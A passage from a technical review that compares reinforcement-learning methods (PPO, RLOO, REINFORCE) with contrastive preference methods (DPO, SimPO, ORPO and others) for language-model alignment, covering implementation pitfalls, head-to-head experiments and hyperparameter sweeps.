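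One of them concerns the end of a response. Training batches need responses of equal length, so programs fill the shorter ones with a padding token and exclude it from the loss. Many programs use the end-of-sequence token as padding, which also excludes the real end of each summary from the loss. The model then never learns to stop, and during PPO its summaries run on to the length limit. This also makes the reward unreliable, because the reward model has learned to give its score at the end-of-sequence token and its output at any other position means little. Huang and colleagues use a separate padding token and give a fixed score of −1 to any summary that lacks an end-of-sequence token.

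Dropout causes a less visible problem. It switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, so the same model gives the same token a slightly different probability on each pass. PPO depends on the ratio between such probabilities. If a token has a log-probability of −2.0 when the policy generates it and −2.3 when training begins, the ratio is $e^{-0.3}=0.74$, which is outside PPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 even though no parameter has changed. The same noise affects the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues therefore turn dropout off.

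The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the differences between rewards, so two equally accurate reward models may give scores with quite different averages. Huang and colleagues shift the scores so that the reference summaries average zero. They also start the critic from the reward model's parameters, because a critic that starts badly gives poor advantage estimates early in training, when the policy may already be moving in the wrong direction.

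DPO avoids most of these problems. It can suffer from the same padding error, but it does not score unfinished text, train a critic or compare probabilities from different stages of sampling. Mistakes in a PPO program also rarely stop it from running. The resulting model writes passable text but scores somewhat worse than it should, and nobody can tell from the win rate alone whether the implementation is faulty or the method is weak.

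Hejna and colleagues describe similar trouble in robotics, even after spending "a lot of time tuning PPO". They found it crucial to keep the policy's random variation above a minimum and the reward model's scores between 0 and 1. Even then, PPO was very sensitive to the KL coefficient. Xu and colleagues later tested which PPO settings matter most for language models.

The best protection is to reproduce a known PPO result before using PPO as a baseline. Huang and colleagues did this, and their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter checkpoint that OpenAI released. Researchers who cannot do this can at least report whether PPO beat the SFT model it started from, how the reward and KL divergence changed, and how many responses ended properly. The public dialogue model that Rafailov and colleagues tried would have failed the first of these tests, and they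 were right not to present DPO's win over it as a win over PPO.

### Recent papers and the audit

Some recent work, including the AuxDPO experiments of Gopalan and colleagues, still has no reward-based baseline. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also lacks one, though it is a broad evaluation of DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks, starting from base, SFT and instruction-tuned models. The methods often came close to their best performance with only part of the training data, and they improved mathematical problem-solving more than complex reasoning. These results help a developer who has already chosen a contrastive method, but they don't show whether PPO would have gained more from the same data or kept improving for longer.

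Liu and colleagues likewise benchmark DPO variants, and they motivate DPO by reinforcement learning's instability and heavy use of compute. Both are real disadvantages, but neither implies that reinforcement learning produces a worse final model. A paper that only claims to improve on DPO can reasonably omit PPO, since a tuned PPO run takes a lot of compute. The omission becomes a problem when readers add up such improvements and conclude that contrastive methods now outperform reinforcement learning.

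In the table, "own" means that the researchers who proposed the method trained the baseline themselves.

| Method and task | Models | Reward-based baseline | Tuning | Judge | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, film reviews | GPT-2 Large | PPO, own, with learned and true rewards | Four KL targets for PPO, four values of β for DPO | Sentiment classifier | Higher reward than PPO at the same KL |
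| DPO, TL;DR | GPT-J 6B | PPO, trainer unclear | No PPO search reported; β hardly tuned | GPT-4 and 25 volunteers | 61% against 57%; 58% in direct human comparison |
| DPO, dialogue | Pythia 2.8B | Public PPO model, too weak to use; best-of-128 instead | Only prompts and temperatures for the PPO model | GPT-4 | Similar to or better than best-of-128 |
| CPL, robot arm | Small control networks | P-IQL and, for state inputs, PPO, both own | Extensive for PPO; P-IQL settings fixed as data grew | Success in the simulator | 0.5 to 10.4 points above P-IQL; 6.7 to 8.3 above PPO |
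| SimPO, chat | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | None | 12 combinations for DPO, 48 for SimPO | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.8 to 6.4 points above DPO on AlpacaEval 2 |
| ORPO, small models | OPT 125M to 1.3B | PPO, own | One main configuration; β fixed for DPO | Reward model trained on the same data | At least 65% wins against PPO |
| ORPO, chat | Mistral 7B | No controlled PPO run | Other developers' released models | GPT-4 models | About level with DPO-trained Zephyr |
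| AuxDPO, multiple-choice questions | Llama 3.1 8B | None | Contrastive baselines only | Known answers | 6 points above the next-best contrastive method |

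## Head-to-head experiments on the same preference data

The researchers who introduced contrastive methods had little reason to get the best results from PPO. Four studies from 2024 provide a better test, because in each one a single team trained models with both DPO and at least one reward-based method, mostly from the same starting model and the same preference pairs. Three of these teams had a stake in reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether PPO could do better on academic benchmarks than its reputation suggested, and Ahmadian and colleagues were arguing for simpler algorithms such as RLOO. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) were demonstrating a new reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Ivison and colleagues had the most neutral aim, to measure how much each part of preference training contributes.

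### PPO's settings can reverse the ranking

Tuning mattered most on programming problems. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters on APPS, a set of introductory, interview and competition problems. They measured pass@5, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of five attempts. They started with a fairly standard PPO implementation and a batch size of 64, then added three changes one at a time. The table shows results for the 34-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how a separate reward model scored a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on Anthropic's dialogue data.

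| Training | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | Dialogue reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |
| Iterative DPO, for comparison | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 0.678 |

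With the baseline settings, PPO solved less than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from, and far fewer than iterative DPO. With all three changes, its solve rate was 10 percentage points higher than iterative DPO's. The model, problems and reward stayed the same throughout. Testing only the baseline settings would have shown a large advantage for the contrastive method.

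Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch mean from each advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation. On APPS, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. If 8 of 64 programs pass and the critic predicts the average reward of 1.25, the raw advantages are 8.75 for the successes and −1.25 for the failures, ignoring the KL penalty. Normalisation turns them into about 2.6 and −0.4, so the size of an update no longer depends on the arbitrary choice of 10 as the reward for passing.

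Larger batches help most when successes are rare. Suppose the model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts. A batch of 64 programs then has a 27% chance of containing no correct one, in which case the policy learns only what to avoid. This almost never happens in a batch of 512, Xu and colleagues' default size.

The last change updates the reference model slowly, as an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it ends up from the SFT model. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference limits the policy's performance on difficult tasks. With this change, their best PPO runs did not optimise quite the same objective as DPO, whose derivation assumes a fixed reference.

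On dialogue, the three changes together raised PPO's score by only 0.012. Its baseline score of 0.706 was already well above ordinary DPO's 0.611. A team that tested its PPO implementation only on dialogue could therefore miss problems that would make a comparison on code misleading.

A single score can also hide part of the harm from training. On CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, baseline PPO raised the share of problems solved within 10 attempts from 0.9% to 4.3%, but lowered the share solved within 1,000 attempts from 12.0% to 7.7%. The model had probably become better at the solutions it already produced most often, but lost the variety that made extra attempts useful. The tuned version improved both figures, to 6.8% and 21.4%.

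### Code with rewards from tests

The rest of the programming results favour PPO, though not at every size. On introductory APPS problems, PPO scored slightly below SFT at 7 billion parameters (29.4% against 30.0%), but 2.7 points above it at 13 billion and 5.8 points above it at 34 billion. Iterative DPO scored 20.9% on the same problems at 7 billion parameters, and it scored below SFT at every model size and difficulty level.

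The gap was wider on CodeContest. Each model generated 1,000 programs per problem. These were run on the public tests, and ten were submitted for the hidden tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. After one pass through the data, the DPO model generated many meaningless code fragments.

A score of zero suggests a failed training run more than a weak method. A DPO baseline that falls below its SFT model deserves as much suspicion as a PPO baseline that does. Xu and colleagues fixed DPO's learning rate at 10⁻⁶ and its β at 0.1, and searched only over batch sizes. In a separate check, they varied β from 0.05 to 0.2, and DPO's average score on APPS hardly changed. They describe no search over learning rates, although a lower rate is an obvious remedy for a model whose performance collapses within an epoch. Ivison and colleagues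 tried three learning rates for DPO and chose one that was half of Xu and colleagues'.

The two methods also received different feedback. PPO trained for 16 epochs and learned from test results on programs that the current policy had just written. For iterative DPO on APPS, Xu and colleagues had the base model write five programs per problem and labelled them with the same tests. When all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. Ordinary DPO on CodeContest trained only on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. Dataset programs may differ greatly from what the model would write, and training on them seems to hurt DPO in particular. DPO on APPS averaged 0.24% when it started from the pre-trained 13-billion-parameter model, which had not yet learned to imitate solutions, and 12.8% when it started from the SFT model. PPO scored 13.8% and 15.1%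 from the same two starting points.

These programming experiments show that when a reliable test exists, PPO can use it on every new attempt, and that the DPO versions Xu and colleagues tried could not get the same benefit. None of the experiments used a learned reward model, so they do not show whether fitting one to preference pairs is worthwhile.

### Chat and summaries

Xu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, where both methods learned from preferences alone. The separate reward model scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718, so generating new responses closed about 60% of DPO's gap to PPO. PPO's lead over standard DPO on this measure did not depend on a careful choice of β, because PPO's worst result with a KL penalty, 0.629 at β = 0.2, was above standard DPO's best.

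GPT-4 and human judges found a smaller difference. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. The 95% interval for that 12-point lead is about ±16 points. Human judges preferred PPO's response 45% of the time and DPO's 29%. When GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the chosen ones in the dataset, PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 55%.

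A smaller experiment by Xu and colleagues bears on the prediction that DPO's performance drops more than PPO's when the preference data covers fewer kinds of response. They trained models with both methods again, using only the helpfulness subset of the data. PPO's reward fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544. They concluded that the effect was worse for DPO, which ended close to the SFT model's 0.532. DPO did lose a larger share of its gain over SFT, keeping 14% while PPO kept 38%, but PPO's reward fell more in absolute terms. The subset was also smaller than the full dataset, so coverage was not the only thing that changed.

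Ahmadian and colleagues obtained a very different result for PPO. They trained Pythia 6.9B on TL;DR summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues, and Llama 7B on the dialogues. In each setting the policy and the reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint. GPT-4 compared 1,000 responses per method with human-written summaries or with the chosen responses in the dialogue data. The table gives the win rates in per cent. It includes RAFT, which samples several responses, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest and trains the policy to imitate it.

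| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 4 samples per prompt | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

DPO did about as well as PPO on summaries and far better in dialogue, but this PPO run almost certainly did not work properly. With Llama, PPO's dialogue responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. The reward model does not explain such short responses, since RLOO got higher rewards from the same reward model with much longer ones. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO, and they attribute its weakness to the method itself, in particular to the critic and the treatment of each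 token as a separate action. But Xu and colleagues trained a good dialogue policy with PPO using the same kind of data and a model of the same size, so settings are at least as likely a cause.

RLOO beat DPO in all three settings. The better of RLOO's two versions won by 11.3 points on summaries but by only 2.2 points in dialogue with Llama. If the two win rates were independent, the interval for the 2.2-point difference would be ±4.2 points. The paper describes a choice of three learning rates for RLOO but no learning-rate search for DPO. However, the judge's bias toward long answers should have favoured DPO here, because its responses were much longer than RLOO's.

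With two samples per prompt, RLOO has a close relation to contrastive training. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the other's, so the two advantages are equal and opposite. Ahmadian and colleagues show that the update then comes from the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{R(y_+)-R(y_-)}{2}\,\big(-\log\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)\big)$$

where $y_+$ is the response with the higher penalised reward and the reward difference acts as a fixed weight. Like DPO, this raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other. The weight depends on how much better the winner is. Rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 give a weight of 0.5, while rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 give only 0.05. DPO's weight depends on the policy's own margin between the responses, so it treats a narrow preference and an obvious one alike if their margins are the same.

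Since the two losses are so similar, RLOO's advantage may come less from reinforcement learning itself than from the reward model's scores on fresh responses. RAFT's results also suggest this. With four samples per prompt, RAFT beat DPO in every setting too, even though it uses plain imitation, with no policy gradient and no rejected responses.

### REINFORCE and PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model

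Wang and colleagues at Nvidia also found a large gap between two reward-based methods. They started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, already a capable chat model, and used just 6,766 unusually high-quality preference pairs. Three to five people compared each pair of responses and recorded how strong their preference was. The researchers discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference.

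They tested three versions of DPO. One used the ordinary loss, another required a larger margin for stronger preferences, and the third multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The DPO row in the table shows the best result from the three versions on each test. PPO ran for two rounds, and the second used the best checkpoint from the first as its starting point and reference model. Their REINFORCE runs used four samples per prompt and a leave-one-out baseline, so they amount to RLOO.

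| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Mean response length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO, best version | 8.74 | 41.1 | 52.9 | about 1,500 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

PPO's lead over DPO is modest. The two tie on MT-Bench, which Wang and colleagues also used to choose checkpoints. PPO's 2.7-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 is within sampling error, and only its 5.7-point lead on Arena-Hard exceeds it. REINFORCE beat PPO by 13.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 26.4 on Arena-Hard with the same reward model and prompts. The choice between these two reward-based algorithms therefore affected scores several times as much as the choice between PPO and DPO.

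Wang and colleagues suggest that PPO's learned critic introduces bias and instability, which the leave-one-out baseline avoids. REINFORCE also reached much higher rewards than PPO in training. Ahmadian and colleagues independently found the same ranking, so a simple bug in one team's PPO code is a less likely explanation. But Wang and colleagues modelled their REINFORCE setup on the earlier paper, and neither team shows that its PPO performed as well as PPO can.

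Longer responses probably account for part of REINFORCE's score on Arena-Hard. Using an earlier set of results, Li and colleagues found that asking a Llama 3.1 70B model for more detail can add nine points on that test. Subtracting nine points would still leave about 20 of the 29 that REINFORCE gained over its starting model. The AlpacaEval 2 score already corrects for length.

DPO had less data to learn from than the reward model, because it saw only the preference pairs. Wang and colleagues first trained the reward model to predict separate human ratings of how helpful each response was, then trained it on the pairs. Finally, they extrapolated its parameters further in the direction of the pair training, choosing the amount by search. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, the ratings raised accuracy from 92.7% to 93.7% and the extrapolation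 raised it to 94.1%. These improvements are small, so they probably don't explain a 32-point gap between REINFORCE and DPO on Arena-Hard. Still, being able to learn from ratings as well as pairs is a practical advantage of a separate reward model.

### Safety

Safety training is a harder test of what each method learns from a preference because its two aims, helpfulness and harmlessness, can conflict. Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels helpfulness and harm separately. They treated the more helpful response as the preferred one if both were safe, and the safer response as preferred otherwise. They scored the results with models released with the dataset. In the paper's main comparison, which used Llama 2 7B, 95.8% of DPO's responses were safe, compared with 99.5% of PPO's. PPO's responses were also much more helpful, scoring 1.69 against −2.86 for DPO on a scale where zero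 is the score of the dataset developers' own model.

Matching figures elsewhere in the paper suggest that those two runs differed in more than the method. DPO apparently started from a model that had already imitated safe responses, and trained on a filtered set of pairs. PPO apparently started from a general instruction-following model and used every pair. The paper contains enough other runs for a closer comparison:

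| Starting model and preference pairs | DPO: safe | DPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe | PPO: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General SFT model, all pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| SFT on safe responses, all pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| No pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 | 92.6% | 5.88 |
| No pairs with two unsafe or two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

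In the upper two rows, where the starting models match, PPO's lead is larger than in the headline comparison. DPO also improves greatly when the training data excludes pairs with two unsafe responses, probably because DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one even when both are harmful. A reward model can learn from the same pair that one response is less bad, and PPO can then move towards something better than either.

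The bottom row reverses the ranking. Only pairs with two safe responses taught helpfulness, so without them the reward model scored responses on safety alone. PPO optimised that reward so thoroughly that the model often refused to answer at all, and its helpfulness fell far below DPO's. PPO's strength as an optimiser is therefore a disadvantage when the reward leaves out something important. In both filtered rows, PPO again seems to have started from the general SFT model and DPO from the safer one, so small differences between them mean little, but the drop of about 14 points in PPO's helpfulness between the last two rows is not small.

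Iterative DPO, using labels from a learned reward model, reached 99.9% safe responses after three rounds, matching PPO. With the older Llama 7B, it finished slightly ahead, at 100% against PPO's 98.6%. Its helpfulness never recovered; with Llama 2, the score was still −2.96 after four rounds. Nearly every response was already safe by the later rounds, and further improvements in the harm score came mostly from making those responses safer.

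### The average lead across eleven benchmarks

Ivison and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons and found the smallest difference. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an openly released fine-tune of Llama 2, and trained it with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and took PPO's prompts from that dataset. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs each, while Chatbot Arena had 20,465. They evaluated the models on eleven benchmarks in six categories, including school mathematics, Python programming and refusals of harmful requests.

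PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, by a mean of 0.7 points. Its lead was 1.2 points on both UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena, 0.6 on StackExchange, 0.3 on Nectar and 0.1 on Anthropic's dialogues. PPO scored higher in some categories and lower in others. The table's DPO and PPO columns are averages over the five datasets.

| Category | SFT | DPO | PPO | PPO minus DPO | Largest difference on one dataset |
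|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 | +2.9 | Nectar, +6.6 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 87.6 | 89.8 | +2.3 | Chatbot Arena, +12.1 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.5 | 49.8 | +1.3 | Nectar, +5.4 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 49.1 | 49.2 | +0.1 | UltraFeedback, +1.6 |
| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.3 | −0.1 | UltraFeedback, +0.7 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 62.4 | 59.9 | −2.5 | Nectar, −8.0 |
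| Average | 56.8 | 57.7 | 58.4 | +0.7 | UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena, +1.2 |

More than half of the coding gap exists because DPO made the model worse at coding than it was after SFT. The safety gap comes from training on Chatbot Arena votes, which made the model much less safe with either method, but less so with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO on average. So PPO's advantage in these two categories came mainly from preserving existing skills better, which a test of chat quality alone would have missed.

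Truthfulness is measured by a single benchmark, TruthfulQA, but makes up a sixth of the overall average. Most of PPO's shortfall in truthfulness comes from Nectar, the dataset on which it gained most in coding and reasoning. Ivison and colleagues also noticed that PPO-trained models were far more likely to solve math problems step by step without being shown an example, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

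The paper reports that PPO's overall lead is statistically significant at the 5% level. The five differences alone give a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 1.3 points, so PPO's lead is fairly certain but its size is not. Variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. The paper gives two scores for what it describes as the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback, 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in an appendix, a gap nearly as large as PPO's average lead.

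PPO also scored higher than DPO on a newer base model, Llama 3 8B (64.9 against 64.1). The paper's text states that DPO did better there, but its results table shows the opposite, so the text is probably wrong.

### Data, reward models and compute

A lead of 0.7 points is small compared with the effect of the data. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on each of 14 datasets, and its average score ranged from 51.5 with a 2024 collection of Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. Three of the datasets lowered the score below the SFT model's 56.8. UltraFeedback contains both an overall score for each response and separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Choosing pairs from the same responses by the average of the separate scores, instead of by the overall score, raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, as large a gain as changing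 the algorithm.

Better reward models did little to improve PPO. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. When the same reward models were used to pick the best of 16 responses, the larger one improved on SFT by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. Most of the larger model's advantage evidently did not carry over to the policy trained with PPO. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on four times as much data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8 but lowered PPO's average to 61.6.

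PPO can train on unlabelled prompts, which helps if they resemble the intended use. With the 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, accuracy on GSM8K's test questions rose from 46% after SFT to 62%. Mixing extra mathematics and coding prompts into general training did not help, and with Llama 3 the average fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

PPO needed far more compute than DPO for its small average lead. On UltraFeedback, a PPO run took about three days after ten hours of reward-model training, while DPO took nine hours. If the hardware was the same, PPO took about nine times as long, including reward-model training. Generating responses took over 95% of PPO's training time. Ivison and colleagues cut one run from 60 hours to 12 by generating responses in larger batches, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's. Most of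 PPO's advantage on this dataset therefore depended on the slower version, which generates every response with the latest policy.

The effect of longer training also varied by test. Over three epochs of PPO, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but GSM8K accuracy peaked after one epoch, and performance on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow instructions such as a minimum word count, peaked after half an epoch. This disagreement is a reason for caution about the results of Ahmadian and colleagues and the main results of Wang and colleagues, both of which rely on GPT-4 judges alone.

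### Comparing the four studies

| Study | Starting models | Data | Tuning | Training effort | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, chat and safety | Llama 7B, Llama 2 7B | Same datasets, but filtering apparently differed in the headline safety result | Batch size for DPO; three added techniques for PPO | DPO 2 epochs, PPO 5 | Separate reward models; GPT-4 and people for chat | PPO preferred to DPO by 42% to 30% in chat; safer and more helpful in most settings |
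| Xu and colleagues, code | Code Llama 7B to 34B | Test results on fresh programs for PPO, labelled pairs for DPO | As above | DPO 1 epoch, PPO 16 | Unit tests | At 34B, 44.4% for PPO and 34.2% for iterative DPO on introductory problems |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B | Same pairs and prompts | Both methods, on two of the five datasets | DPO 9 hours, PPO about 82 | Eleven benchmarks, mostly without a judge | PPO ahead by 0.7 points |
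| Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B, Llama 7B | Same pairs | Two learning rates for PPO, three for RLOO, no search described for DPO | Two or four samples per prompt for RLOO | GPT-4 | RLOO 2.2 to 11.3 points above DPO; PPO between 1.0 above and 29.9 below |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Same pairs, plus ratings for the reward model | Settings searched; three DPO losses | Two rounds for PPO, four samples per prompt for REINFORCE | GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard scores of 52.9 for DPO, 58.6 for PPO and 85.0 for REINFORCE |

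In all four studies, the best reward-based method beat the best version of DPO on the main measure. This held across chat, summaries, safety and code, and across models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The best reward-based method was not always PPO, which lost badly to DPO in the dialogue experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues. The results support the view that reinforcement learning with a reward can beat offline DPO when researchers get it to work, though it takes more computation and can fail in more ways.

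The size of the advantage is much less certain. It was smallest in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, where the two methods had the most similar data and tuning. The very large gaps appeared where a DPO run had collapsed, as on CodeContest, or where the reward model had extra information, as in Wang and colleagues' work. Four studies with different measures can't establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that the 0.7-point gap is closer to the effect of the algorithm alone than the 32-point gap on Arena-Hard.

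Most of these comparisons changed the source of the responses along with the loss. Only Xu and colleagues included iterative DPO, which closed much of the gap in chat and the safety rate but not in helpfulness or code. None of the four teams used a base model newer than Llama 3.1, so these experiments don't show how large the gap is on current models.

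## Large sweeps over losses, settings and model sizes

Three sweeps cover far more losses, settings or model sizes than the earlier head-to-head studies, which examine a few methods closely. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for good settings separately for each of eight contrastive losses. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, used nearly the same settings for every method. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 17 algorithms a settings search of the same size. The results conflict on how much the choice of loss matters and on whether SimPO is one of the best losses or the worst. Much of the conflict comes from how each team chose its settings.

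| Sweep | Models | Training signal | Settings | Reward-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B; Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B for maths | Fixed preference pairs | Separate search for each loss | None |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 Instruct, 0.5B to 7B | Pairs built from the model's own answers to school maths problems | Nearly the same for every method | Three versions of GRPO, at 0.5B and 1.5B only |
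| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B | A learned reward model or a scoring formula | Three values for each of three settings | PPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and others |

### Eight contrastive losses with separate tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues sorted their losses into two types. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and the preference term of ORPO are pairwise. A pointwise loss has one term that raises the chosen response's score and another that lowers the rejected one's, however large the gap already is. The pointwise losses in the sweep were APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, though Cal-DPO also contains a pairwise term.

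ORPO and ASFT show the distinction most clearly, because both score a response by the same quantity, its log-odds $s(y)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta s(y_w)-\beta s(y_l)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta s(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\beta s(y_l)\big)$$

The ORPO and ASFT tested here are modified versions of the original methods, which include an imitation term in the loss and have no β. The researchers moved imitation into a separate SFT stage and added β so that all eight losses could go through the same pipeline. On Llama 3.1 8B, the separate stage raised ORPO's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%, and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%. Tuning β then added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT in the main 8B experiments, and 43.4 points for ASFT on TL;DR summaries. The results below are therefore not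 evidence about ORPO as originally proposed.

In the main chat experiments, the models first learned to imitate UltraChat, a large set of example conversations, and then trained on UltraFeedback pairs. In the maths experiments, Qwen models trained on pairs of worked solutions, and their score is an average over six tests with known answers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Mean of three best settings, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Maths, 14B |
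|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 5.0 | 10.3 | | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
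| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

At 3B the losses score almost the same on AlpacaEval 2. At 8B the pairwise losses beat the pointwise losses by 5.1 points on average, and the weakest pairwise loss beats the strongest pointwise loss by 3.6. No pairwise loss is clearly the best. ORPO leads DPO by 1.4 points, but each score has a standard error of about 0.8. ORPO also falls from first to last of the four when each method's three best settings are averaged, which suggests that its top score was partly luck.

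On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, though some margins were tiny. IPO had the best length-controlled score, 24.5%, while SimPO scored 23.1% and Cal-DPO 22.5%. In maths, the scores of the two types of loss overlapped at 7B but not at 14B, where the average gap was 1.5 points.

The researchers tested the grouping by listing all 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. At 8B, the actual division gave the largest difference on each of the four chat measures. For any one measure, the probability of this is 1 in 70, or 0.014, if the type makes no difference. That is the smallest value this test can produce, and it only means that the top four methods were the four pairwise ones. The four measures come from the same trained models, so they are not independent confirmations.

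Comparisons that change only the type of loss are stronger evidence. ORPO and ASFT tied at 3B, but ORPO was 7.4 points ahead at 8B. The team also tested two scoring formulas from other papers, each in a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On the 14B maths model, the pairwise version scored 2.4 points higher with one formula and 0.9 higher with the other. At 7B the differences were 0.2 and 0.3 points. Switching between pairwise losses with different scoring formulas, such as DPO and ORPO, made no consistent difference.

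The plan was to test six β values and four learning rates for each loss, but the number of combinations tested varied. On Llama 3.1 8B, NCA had 36 combinations, ORPO 24 and DPO 18, while SimPO had seven β values and a single learning rate. The uneven search cannot explain why pointwise losses did worse, because they had at least as many trials as the pairwise ones. It may understate DPO's performance, because DPO's best learning rate was the highest one tested.

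### What better tuning did to SimPO's lead

SimPO's advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with at least 3.8 in the original SimPO experiments. The DPO baselines in those experiments may explain much of the difference, because the smallest β that Meng and colleagues tried for DPO was 0.01, while Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results with 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B.

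IPO allows a closer comparison, because both teams trained the base version of Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then UltraFeedback. In the SimPO paper, IPO's coefficient was never below 0.01, and IPO scored 11.8%. In the later sweep, it scored 24.5% with a coefficient of 0.001. SimPO's score rose only from 21.5% to 23.1%, so IPO overtook it. The teams also used different SFT learning rates and sampling temperatures, but their SFT models scored similarly, at 8.4% and 6.9%. IPO most likely did poorly in the SimPO paper because the coefficients tried there were too high.

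Meng and colleagues had warned that earlier research may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines. Their own experience shows that even a separate search for each method can miss the settings that work well for one of them.

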